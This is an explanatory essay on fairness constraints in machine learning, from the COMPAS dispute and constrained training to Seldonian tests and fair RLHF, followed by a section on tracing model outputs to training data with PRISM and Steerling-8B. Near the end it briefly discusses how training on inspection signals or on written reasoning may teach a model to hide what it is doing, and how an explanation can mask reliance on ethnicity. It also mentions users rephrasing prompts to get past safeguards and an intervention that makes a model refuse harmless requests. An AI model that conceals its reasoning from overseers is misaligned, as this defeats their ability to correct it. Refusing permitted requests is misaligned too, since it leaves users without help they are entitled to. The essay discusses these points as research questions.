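With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the FPR is $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 20\%$ for group A and $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 5\%$ for group B. Only the base rate differs between the two calculations. When base rates differ, a model that makes both false positives and false negatives cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups, however its developer trains it.

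The lender could get equalized odds by having the model flag 16 reliable borrowers in group B instead of 4. The false positive rate would then be 20% in both groups, but a flag in group B would be right only half the time. Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy, since a perfectly accurate model would flag 50 people in group A and 20 in group B.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, and both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 Broward County defendants in Chouldechova's analysis, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPVs and false negative rates were equal across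 the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The real ratio was higher because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants.

### Putting the condition into training

Once the lender has picked a definition, the developer writes it as an inequality. For demographic parity to within 5 percentage points, this is $|r_A - r_B| \le 0.05$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the average probabilities of a flag in groups A and B. The developer uses probabilities rather than yes-or-no decisions because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every decision unchanged, so the gradient of a constraint on decisions would usually be zero.

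Next, the developer adds the inequality to the loss with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\left(|r_A - r_B| - 0.05\right)$$

Training then alternates between two updates. One moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way in the direction that lowers this sum, and the other adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\left(|r_A - r_B| - 0.05\right)\right)$$

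Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 1 and the gap is 0.30. The multiplier rises to 0.25, and unfairness now adds to the loss. If the gap shrinks to 0.20, the multiplier rises by 0.15, to 0.40. It keeps rising until the gap falls to 0.05. Training adjusts the weight that the developer would have to guess in advance with an ordinary loss term.

Agarwal and colleagues' method works with almost any algorithm for training yes-or-no classifiers that can assign a different penalty to each mistake. To enforce demographic parity, the method changes the penalty for flagging someone from group $a$ by $\lambda_a / p_a - \sum_{a'} \lambda_{a'}$, where $\lambda_a$ is the group's current multiplier and $p_a$ is its share of the data. If groups A and B are the same size and their multipliers are 0.1 and −0.1, the penalty rises by 0.2 for flagging anyone in A and falls by 0.2 for flagging anyone in B.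 After training a classifier with these penalties, the method measures how far the results break the constraint, adjusts the multipliers and trains another classifier. It stops when no other classifier would lower the total penalty much and no other multipliers would raise it much.

The result is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, and a random draw decides which one classifies each applicant. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers, which a lender might find hard to defend. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of multipliers and keeps a single classifier, but with four groups the grid already needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

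They prove that the mixture comes close to the lowest error possible under the constraint. How closely it meets the constraint on new people depends on how many training examples each group has. The shortfall typically shrinks with the square root of that number, so a group with a hundredth as many examples as another has ten times the margin of error. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness in Binary and Multi-class Classification Tasks* (2026) extends the method and its guarantees to decisions with more than two outcomes and to several constraints at once.

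### Changing the data or the thresholds instead

A developer can also keep the training algorithm unchanged and reweight the data beforehand so that group and outcome are no longer correlated. In the lending example, reweighting would count each defaulter as 0.7 of a person in A and 1.75 in B, and would bring both groups' weighted default rate to 35%. Alternatively, the developer can train an ordinary model and then set a separate flagging threshold for each group.

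Agarwal and colleagues compared these approaches on four datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, with between 7,918 and 60,420 records. Nearly every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although errors rose noticeably on the occupation data, which came from a Dutch census. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity. Adjusting thresholds reduced the disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes produced more errors than constrained training did at a similar disparity. Constrained training generally matched or beat the alternatives.

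Separate thresholds also require the lender to know each applicant's group when making a decision, whereas constrained training requires this information only while the model trains. The experiments did not measure that advantage because the researchers gave every method the group as an input throughout, to keep the comparison fair.

### Testing the model before release

A model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new people. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a class of algorithms that check for this. They called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function $g$, which is positive when a model is unfair, and a tolerable probability of failure $\delta$. Training on data $D$ with the algorithm $a$ must then satisfy

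$$P[g(a(D)) \le 0] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The probability is over the random sampling of the data. With $\delta = 0.05$, if many lenders each took a fresh sample from the same population and trained a model on it, at most 5% of them would get an unfair model.

Users do not need to know how to program the constraint. *AI Safety*, the UMass research team's own introduction, gives the example of typing `| FN[male] - FN[female] | ≤ 0.1` to keep the false negative rates of men and women within 10 percentage points of each other. The algorithm splits the data in two and uses one part to find a candidate model that is accurate and seems fair. It then uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the user can collect more data, relax the limit or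 keep the old system.

The split matters because a search through many candidates tends to find one that looks fair on the search data by luck. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the work, stresses that the candidate must not depend on the test data in any way. Because a candidate that looked fair by luck can then fail the test, *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) doubles the width of the confidence interval during the search.

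Suppose the lender allows a 10-point gap in the share of people flagged, sets $\delta = 0.05$ and holds out 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group. The candidate flags 32% of A and 29% of B, an observed gap of 3 points. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the applicants are independent and each result lies between 0 and 1, gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}\right)\ln 40} \approx 0.086$$

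The true gap could therefore be as large as 11.6 points, so the algorithm returns "no solution found". The same observed gap would pass with about 1,500 applicants. A bound based on Student's t-test has a margin of only 5.7 points, so the upper limit is 8.7 and the candidate passes with the original 1,000 applicants. But the t-test assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, so its guarantee is approximate. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such assumptions "quasi-Seldonian".

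Small groups are a bigger obstacle than the choice of bound. If only 50 of the 1,000 applicants came from group B, Hoeffding's margin would be about 20 points, and even a candidate model that flagged the same share of each group would fail.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, and the average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale. The Seldonian versions stayed within their limit of 0.05 and never returned "no solution found". The team then predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, applying five definitions of fairness in turn. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five, and with enough data they did so without a significant loss of accuracy. Fairlearn,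 the software that implements Agarwal and colleagues' method, violated at least one. The comparison is a little harsh on Fairlearn because its designers did not build it for all five definitions.

The method also works for harms unrelated to fairness. In simulations of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, an ordinary algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements after one to five months of simulated data.

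*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies the same test to constraints on the later effects of decisions, such as a loan's effect on the borrower. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the chance that its algorithm returns a solution approaches 100% as data accumulates. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) applies the test to compressed versions of a dataset that other developers will build on, and trains an adversarial model to use them as unfairly as possible.

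### Language models

All these definitions count decisions about people whose group is on record. They are hard to apply to a chatbot, because its users seldom state their ethnicity and measures such as the false positive rate are not defined for free text. Pretraining is especially difficult, since next-token prediction involves neither group labels nor decisions about people, and published fairness constraints for it are hard to find. Researchers have had more success with preference training.

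In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. If 80% of the raters like short answers and 20% like long ones, a single reward model learns to favour short answers for everyone. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) separated the kinds of preference while training the reward. Accuracy at matching people's preferences rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. These results come from a controlled setting without noise, where preferences separate far more cleanly than they would among real users.

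*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) puts a fairness constraint on the reward model and enforces it with multipliers, much as in the lending example. Its method, FARO, requires the probability that the reward model ranks the answer people preferred higher to be nearly equal across groups. One version of the constraint is called demographic parity, but it is closer to equal accuracy, because ranking the preferred answer higher is the correct result. Another version compares groups only among people who share a legitimately relevant attribute, such as age in an educational chatbot.

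The team trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences with the raters' demographic details, and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyping. On the ambiguous questions, which do not contain enough information to single anyone out, the bias scores were as follows (lower is better):

| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Parity given a relevant attribute |
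|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Accuracy on the same questions fell by at most 1.3 points, and for Phi-3 Mini it rose. Bias fell in every case, though only slightly under equalized odds. The baseline was the original language model, not an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the constraint and how much from the PRISM data. The reward model also picked the answers directly, so these scores do not measure how a chatbot trained on its rewards would behave.

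In a second test, the reward model chose the best of ten answers that the language model wrote about people from many social groups. The most effective constraint reduced Gemma's toxicity to 19% of its usual level, but Phi's to only about 93% and Qwen's to 91%.

Choi and colleagues also prove that further training can increase unfairness by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. A divergence of 0.02 allows an increase of 20 percentage points. A divergence of 0.5 allows 100 points, which is no limit, so the theorem is useful only for a model that has barely changed.

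A held-out test gives a firmer guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) added a Seldonian test to RLHF. A cost model learns from human comparisons to score how harmful an answer is, and a language model passes only if the upper confidence bound on its average cost stays within the limit. The constraint limits harmful answers rather than differences between groups, but the test works for any quantity that a developer can average over held-out cases.

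In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$ and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every candidate passed the test, and a large separate dataset confirmed that all of them met the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so this result is decent support for the theorem. In another experiment, with a single trial at each of five limits, Chittepu and colleagues' method met all five, while an older method with a constraint but no test exceeded the two strictest. However, the guarantee covers only the average score from a cost model. The test misses harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, and a model with a good average can still give a few terrible answers.

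### When groups differ in ways that matter

Equal treatment can be a mistake. *Regulating AI by Design*, part of an EU training course on data protection, gives the example of a hospital that wants a system to assess heart attack risk. The system has to account for the different symptoms men and women have. If it ignored sex, it could miss heart attacks in whichever group had fewer training cases.

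*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that equal error rates are a poor goal too, because a group's false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on how the model treats its members. If 50 more reliable borrowers from group A applied and the lender accepted them all, A's false positive rate would drop from 20% to 10%, but the same ten people would still be refused loans. A developer can also reach parity by making predictions worse. For example, flagging twelve more of B's reliable borrowers at random would equalise the false positive rates without helping anyone in A.

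Part of the answer is to constrain the system's errors instead of its treatment of each group. The hospital can use sex as an input and still require the system to miss the same share of heart attacks in men and women. Thomas and colleagues made a similar choice when predicting students' grades. They objected to predictions that were too high for one sex and too low for the other, but not to higher predictions for one sex, which might be accurate.

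A developer can also rule out levelling down by capping each group's error rate instead of the gap between groups. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of requiring a false positive rate below 20% for women. Making predictions worse for men does not help satisfy that constraint.

Chouldechova replies that unequal error rates have consequences even when they are mathematically unavoidable. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rates are 20% for one group and 5% for another. Among people who would not have reoffended, those in the first group then serve 1.8 months longer on average. A court can avoid imposing this extra time by not basing sentences on the score, a change that no choice of training algorithm could make. Base rates can also mislead, because records of arrests or defaults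 partly reflect how police and lenders treated each group in the past.

I think these replies succeed against the claim that fairness constraints are useless, but they concede that no constraint is right for every application.

### When the population changes

A fairness guarantee applies to the population that supplied the data. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) illustrates this with classifiers that predict income from US state data. When a classifier trained on 2014 data is applied to the 2018 population, it can become less accurate and violate demographic parity more.

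*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when base rates change within groups but the distribution of features among people with the same group and outcome does not. Equalized odds still holds exactly after such a change, but demographic parity may not. If the default rate in group A fell from 50% to 30%, the lender's model would still miss 20% of defaulters and flag 20% of reliable borrowers. But it would flag 38% of the group instead of 50%, and only 63% of the flags would be correct, down from 80%.

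Giguere and colleagues developed Shifty, which extends the Seldonian test to cases where the mix of people changes. It reweights the held-out data to match the expected population. If men were 70% of the sample and will be 50% of future applicants, each man counts as 0.71 of a person and each woman as 1.67. A user who does not know the future mix can give a range, and Shifty tests the worst case within it. On US census data, with a constraint on race and a shift in the proportion of men and women, existing methods sometimes violated the constraint, but Shifty did not. With enough data, Shifty also matched the accuracy of those methods.

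The researchers generated those shifts to fit Shifty's assumptions that only the mix of groups changes and that the new mix falls within the user's range. The guarantee may fail if the women who apply next year differ from the women who applied this year. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) removes the need for a range by training for stability across every possible mix of groups, but it still covers only changes in the mix.

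For chatbots, the population consists of prompts, and some users change their prompts to get around safeguards. Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts after release resemble those in training, and acknowledge that rephrased requests can weaken the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds once an open-weight model is fine-tuned, because the held-out test applied only to the original parameters.

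### The data that fairness requires

Every method that Agarwal and colleagues compared requires the group membership of each person in the training data, and in 2018 they listed fairness without that information as an open problem. This requirement brings fairness into conflict with data minimisation.

For language models, Choi and colleagues suggest taking group labels from annotations, predicting them with a classifier or having a language model infer them from the prompt. A constraint based on inferred labels equalises treatment between the inferred groups, which may not match the groups the developer wanted to protect. Because annotating groups is expensive, *C2PO* (2025) avoids labels by training on automatically mined counterfactual examples. This can reduce a model's reliance on stereotypes, but a developer still needs to know which users belong to which group to verify that two groups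 get equally good answers.

The amount of data needed grows quickly when groups overlap. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four marital statuses make 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. Choi and colleagues cut the number of comparisons to 39 by measuring every group against a single reference group, but this loosens the limit on the difference between any two of the other groups. It also saves computation without increasing the number of people in each group. If the lender's 1,000 held-out applicants were spread evenly over the 40 combinations, each would contain 25 people, and Hoeffding's margin for a single pair would be 38 points. Under a 10-point limit, the algorithm would return "no solution found" for every candidate.

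## Tracing an answer back to concepts and training data

A fairness test can show that a lender's model flags too many people from one group, but it cannot identify which training records caused this. Someone who catches a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a drug has the same difficulty finding the source of the error. Such errors would be easier to correct if the model's answers could be traced to their sources, but ordinary models keep no record of them.

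Each training update slightly changes nearly every parameter, so the final values mix the effects of all the text. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Tracing the Data Trail*, that a model's parameters "do not link back to the training data by default". Often there is no single source to find. For example, a model learns that "Francisco" often follows "San" from many thousands of pages, and removing any one of them would make no difference.

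Training data attribution estimates which training examples influenced a particular output. Most methods do this after training. Two recent designs, PRISM and Steerling-8B, instead change the model so that making a prediction also produces part of the explanation.

### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare. An influence function tries to estimate the result without retraining. Suppose training gave one example slightly more weight. The parameters would shift to lower the loss on that example, and the rest of the data would resist. The resistance is strong where the total loss rises steeply and weak where it is nearly flat. A matrix called the Hessian, $H$, records this curvature for every pair of parameters. If $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example and $g_{\text{test}}$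 is the gradient of the loss on the answer, the influence score is

$$I = g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

A positive score means that the example made the answer more likely. Suppose a model has two parameters that don't interact, with $g_{\text{train}} = (1, 1)$, $g_{\text{test}} = (1, 0.5)$, and a curvature of 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The score is $1/10 + 0.5/1 = 0.6$. Without the curvature it would be 1.5, and most of that would come from the first parameter, which the rest of the data tightly constrains.

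For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries and would fill about four million terabytes, so practical methods approximate its inverse. According to *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), this is risky because the relative error in the result can be as large as the relative error in $H$ multiplied by the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. If that ratio is a million, an error of one part in 10,000 in $H$ could, in the worst case, make the result wrong by 100 times its own size. The method also needs a gradient for every training example, which means storing an enormous number of gradients or recomputing them for each question.

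Even an exactly calculated influence score would not quite predict the effect of retraining, because a language model's loss is not convex (bowl-shaped) and its training stops before reaching a minimum. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, therefore treats a score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a forecast of retraining without it.

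Retraining is also noisy, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models, and that difference can be larger than the effect of one example. Averaging out this noise takes more training runs than anyone could do for a large model. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of the small GPT-2 to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a training set of only 1,024 sequences. Each of 50 seeds required one run on all the data and 50 runs that each left out a single example.

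A check that takes less compute removes half the data at a time. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models, each retrained on a different half of the training text. For each answer, it adds up the influence scores of the examples in each model's half, ranks the models by that sum, and compares the ranking with their actual losses. A method can do well on this test and still be wrong about individual documents, which are usually what an auditor wants to find.

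In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training examples that influence functions rank highest are relevant to the model's output. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, controlling which data each model saw, and studied grammatical constructions and facts. The top examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact in question, and the proportion and kind of relevant examples differed between the two settings. Influence scores are therefore a reasonable way to find candidate sources, but weak evidence that any particular document was responsible for an output.

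### Influence, resemblance and support

Suppose a chatbot states that a certain bridge opened in 1911. Its training data might include a document containing the same sentence, a general history of bridges, and a table of opening dates from which the model actually learned the year. A search for matching text finds the sentence, and a search for similar meaning may well return the history. Only a measure of influence is designed to find the table.

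OLMoTrace (Liu et al., 2025) finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word among trillions of training tokens. A match proves that the text was in the training data, which is often enough for a copyright dispute. It does not prove that the output depended on that document, and the search misses paraphrases.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) study how to find the document that supports an answer, meaning the one that contains the fact the answer states. To ensure they knew the correct source for each answer, they had AI models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist. They then trained nine open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and asked them questions that the articles answered. For each article, they also made decoys that kept the topic, the names and much of the wording but left out the fact. A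 method that relies on resemblance should rank these decoys highly.

The best of eleven standard search methods put a correct source among its top ten results for only 37.3% of answers, averaged over plain questions and four kinds of disguised ones. A ranking model that Li and colleagues trained to reject the decoys reached 52.2%. It still missed the source about half the time, even though the collection was far smaller than any pretraining dataset. The model was also trained on answers whose sources were known, and such answers are scarce for real training data.

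Even a perfect ranking of the documents that support an answer would not show which ones caused it. If five documents state the same fact, all five support the answer, but deleting any one of them might not change it. This distinction matters most when a company says it can "trace" an answer, because the word can mean finding either support or causes.

### Building predictions from prototypes

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer produces a vector $h$, which a matrix $W$ converts into logits, the token scores that go into softmax. PRISM, a design by Ley and colleagues, rebuilds $h$ from a small number of learned vectors called prototypes. Each prototype stands for a recurring pattern in the training text. One responds to phrases such as "The Riverwalk in San" and raises the logits for "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio".

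PRISM compares the direction of $h$ with that of each prototype $p_i$ and sets negative similarities to zero. It then keeps only the largest few, typically 32 out of 16,384 in the biggest models, and uses them as weights $a_i$. Whatever the weighted prototypes fail to reproduce goes into a residual $r$, so that

$$h = \sum_i a_i p_i + r$$

and, since $W$ acts on each term separately, the logits are

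$$Wh = \sum_i a_i (W p_i) + Wr$$

Ley and colleagues show this for a children's story that says something broken can be fixed "with a little". One prototype, for idioms, supports "bit"; another, for practical action, supports "help"; and a third supports "love" and "care". Anyone can look up how much each prototype added to each word and which training passages activate it most strongly.

The equation would hold for any set of vectors, because the residual absorbs the difference. Training has to make the prototypes do most of the work and resemble real text. The ordinary next-token loss keeps the model accurate, and a second term penalises the size of the residual. Two clustering losses then tie the prototypes to the data. With $K$ prototypes and $n$ token positions in a batch, and with $a_{t,i}$ the weight of prototype $i$ at position $t$, they are

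$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} \max_t a_{t,i}, \qquad L_2 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \max_i a_{t,i}$$

Lowering $L_1$ pulls every prototype toward the nearest token vector in the batch, and lowering $L_2$ pulls every token vector toward its nearest prototype. In models trained on simple children's stories, the clustering losses raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real token from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. Removing the prototypes from the trained model raised the loss by about 8, compared with 0.6 for removing the residual.

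This structure is hard to add after training. When Ley and colleagues fitted prototypes to an already trained model, the same similarity reached at most 0.47. This is some of the best evidence that traceability works better when it is built in during training.

Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary, or dense, models of the same size after training both on 10 billion tokens. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, in per cent:

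| Training data | Parameters | Dense model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.67 | 47.32 |

The averages are never more than 2.5 points apart, but on one benchmark, of yes-or-no questions, the 760-million-parameter PRISM scored 9 points below its dense counterpart. The two models tied at 1.6 billion parameters. This does not show that the gap closes with size, because that PRISM model used a later, stronger configuration than the smaller ones, and PRISM fell behind again on the other dataset. There it needed 50 billion tokens to match what the dense model had achieved with 10 billion. The prototypes add only 1.7% to the largest model's parameters and slow its training by less than 3%.

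PRISM makes attribution faster by computing influence only through the prototypes. Each training token activates just a few prototypes, so its gradient is zero for the rest, and a short record of the active prototypes, their weights and the correct next token is enough to calculate its influence. A program can save these records once and reuse them for every later question. On a model with 124 million parameters, this was 470 times as fast (Ley and colleagues round this to 500) as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to ordinary influence functions, under the same memory limit. Nearly all of the gain comes from the saved records, since without them PRISM was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC.

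The method is fast, but the accuracy of its answers is less certain. The saved records recovered roughly 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%. The rankings also overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, which Ley and colleagues rightly do not treat as the truth. These comparisons used five story prompts, and nobody has yet checked the scores by retraining PRISM without the examples it identifies. There is reason to expect retraining to give somewhat different results, because the scores hold the rest of the network fixed, while a training example also changes the layers that decide which prototypes become active. Those layers contain about 98% of the largest model's parameters.

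### A layer of named concepts

After training, an AI model names PRISM's prototypes based on the text that activates them. A concept bottleneck starts with named concepts, and in the original version (Koh et al., 2020), the prediction depends only on those concepts. This is practical for knee X-rays, where doctors can list the relevant features, but no list could cover everything a language model writes about.

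The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, around a looser version of the idea. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how it works. Steerling is a diffusion model, meaning that it fills in masked tokens within a block of 64 instead of always adding the next one. Before the final vector $h$ becomes a set of logits, a concept module splits it into

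$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts, which were named before training. Similarly, $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for about 101,000 discovered concepts, which the model learned on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is a residual. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

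Nobody had a suitable list of concepts, so Guide Labs made one. An AI model tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million different tags. Software then grouped the tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. An AI model named the remaining groups, and a smaller model labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text. The discovered concepts began without names, but some are easy to recognise. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling and another that responds to "you" in six languages.

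Four losses train the model together. One is the usual loss for predicting masked tokens. The concept loss teaches the module to recognise labelled concepts. The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word, so the model combines its estimates $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at each position $t$ into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

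If the estimates for a three-word passage are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the result is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.6$. A reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent what the known ones leave out, which keeps the residual small. An independence loss penalises overlap between the known and discovered concepts.

Because the last step is linear, every logit is a sum of contributions. Suppose the model has to complete "After the appeal, the judge reduced the", and consider just two candidates, with made-up numbers:

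| Contribution from | "sentence" | "price" |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentencing | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Retail prices | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Discovered concepts | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 1.4 |

If these were the only candidates, softmax would give "sentence" a probability of 83%. To suppress the sentencing concept, a user could subtract its whole row. That lowers the logit for "sentence" to 0.6, but it also raises the one for "price" to 2.0, even though the concept never promoted that word. Guide Labs found that subtraction of this kind fills the text with odd words. When it removed a concept about publishing, for example, the model became more likely to write "problem" and "breakpoints". Steerling therefore subtracts only the positive contributions:

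$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v - s \cdot \max(0, a_v)$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $a_v$ is how strongly the concept promotes that token and $s$ is the strength of the suppression. With $s$ set to cancel the concept exactly, "sentence" falls to 0.6 and "price" stays at 1.4, so the probability of "sentence" drops to 31%. Steerling also pushes the vectors in earlier layers away from the concept, which the example leaves out.

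Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tested this control on prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. The proportion of harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, a better result than fine-tuning a Llama model of the same size on 10,000 corrective examples, but 29% is still high. The test also combined suppression with a stronger intervention, which overwrites the model's concepts with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". This intervention would make the model refuse a harmless request just as easily, so somebody has to decide when to use it. Users of the open-weight version can leave the control off.

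### What the concepts cost

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Its share shrinks in larger models because the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network grows.

To test whether the concept module reduces accuracy, Guide Labs trained small models with and without it, using both diffusion and standard next-token designs. The module slightly changed the relation between computing power and loss, and the penalty did not grow with scale. Guide Labs used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. Measures of interpretability, such as how much of each prediction passes through the concepts, also improved as computing power increased.

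The runs used to fit the curves range from about $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50, although Guide Labs describes these experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of these runs. The smallest models were also unusual because the concept module can make up most of a tiny network. As the module's share of the network shrinks, loss falls quickly, which can make the trend for larger models look better than it is. I would trust the finding that the penalty is modest up to 8 billion parameters more than any forecast for a frontier model.

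Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The six models that Guide Labs compares it with average about 58%, but they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling beats Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but is well behind Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). All six date from early 2025 or before, and they differ from Steerling in both training data and design. Isolating the concept module's effect on performance at full size would require comparing Steerling with an 8-billion-parameter version that lacks the module, and no such version exists.

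### What Steerling's data tracing finds

Guide Labs promises in its model announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), to trace any group of tokens to the training data that "drove the output". The later technical paper claims much less, stating that the tracing retrieves similar text and does not estimate the effect of removing a training example.

The retrieval uses an index of all 11 billion training passages, each converted into a vector by a separate, smaller model. When Steerling produces an answer, another small network translates its internal vectors into the same form, and a search returns the passages whose vectors match most closely. When asked whether to put all one's savings into a single stock, Steerling advised against it, and the search returned three passages about risk and investment, each with a similarity of 0.96. These passages are plausible sources for the answer, but thousands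 of other pages of financial advice are too.

Guide Labs argues for such retrieval on the grounds that similarity should reflect how the model represents text, which it says is guaranteed when the same encoder is used for both prediction and retrieval. Steerling uses different encoders, so the guarantee does not apply. The search's reported accuracy of 96.8% measures how often the index finds a passage when given that same passage as the query, not how often the search finds the source of an answer, which Li and colleagues tested and found difficult.

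Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these claims. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a platform that runs on Steerling-8B, which the company offers to partners by invitation. Three of PRISM's four authors work or have worked at Guide Labs, so PRISM is not independent of the company either.

### Does the model really use its concepts?

Soon after the release, an online forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to activate labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post compared this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it, which may teach the model to hide what it is doing. Penalties on a model's written reasoning may have the same effect.

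The objection fails if taken literally, because the concepts are terms in the sum that produces the logits, and changing one changes the output by a known amount. This is an advantage over probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in an ordinary model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

However, the sum describes only the last step. Dozens of layers have already processed the text before the concept module receives $h$, and the module may only be describing a result that those layers determined. Suppose a lender used such a model, and its middle layers inferred an applicant's ethnicity and based a refusal on it. The refusal could still reach the output through a concept labelled "credit history", so the explanation would be wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. Researchers call this concept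 leakage, and Guide Labs itself gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

Guide Labs sets five conditions for a faithful explanation, and its measurements support some of them better than others:

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | Concepts take part in computing the output | True by design |
| Agreement | A concept's score predicts the effect of editing it | Exact for edits in the concept layer |
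| Validity | Training included the kind of edit people will make | Four short phases of practice late in training |
| Interpretation | Each label describes what its concept encodes | AI judge's average rating of 3.77 out of 5 |
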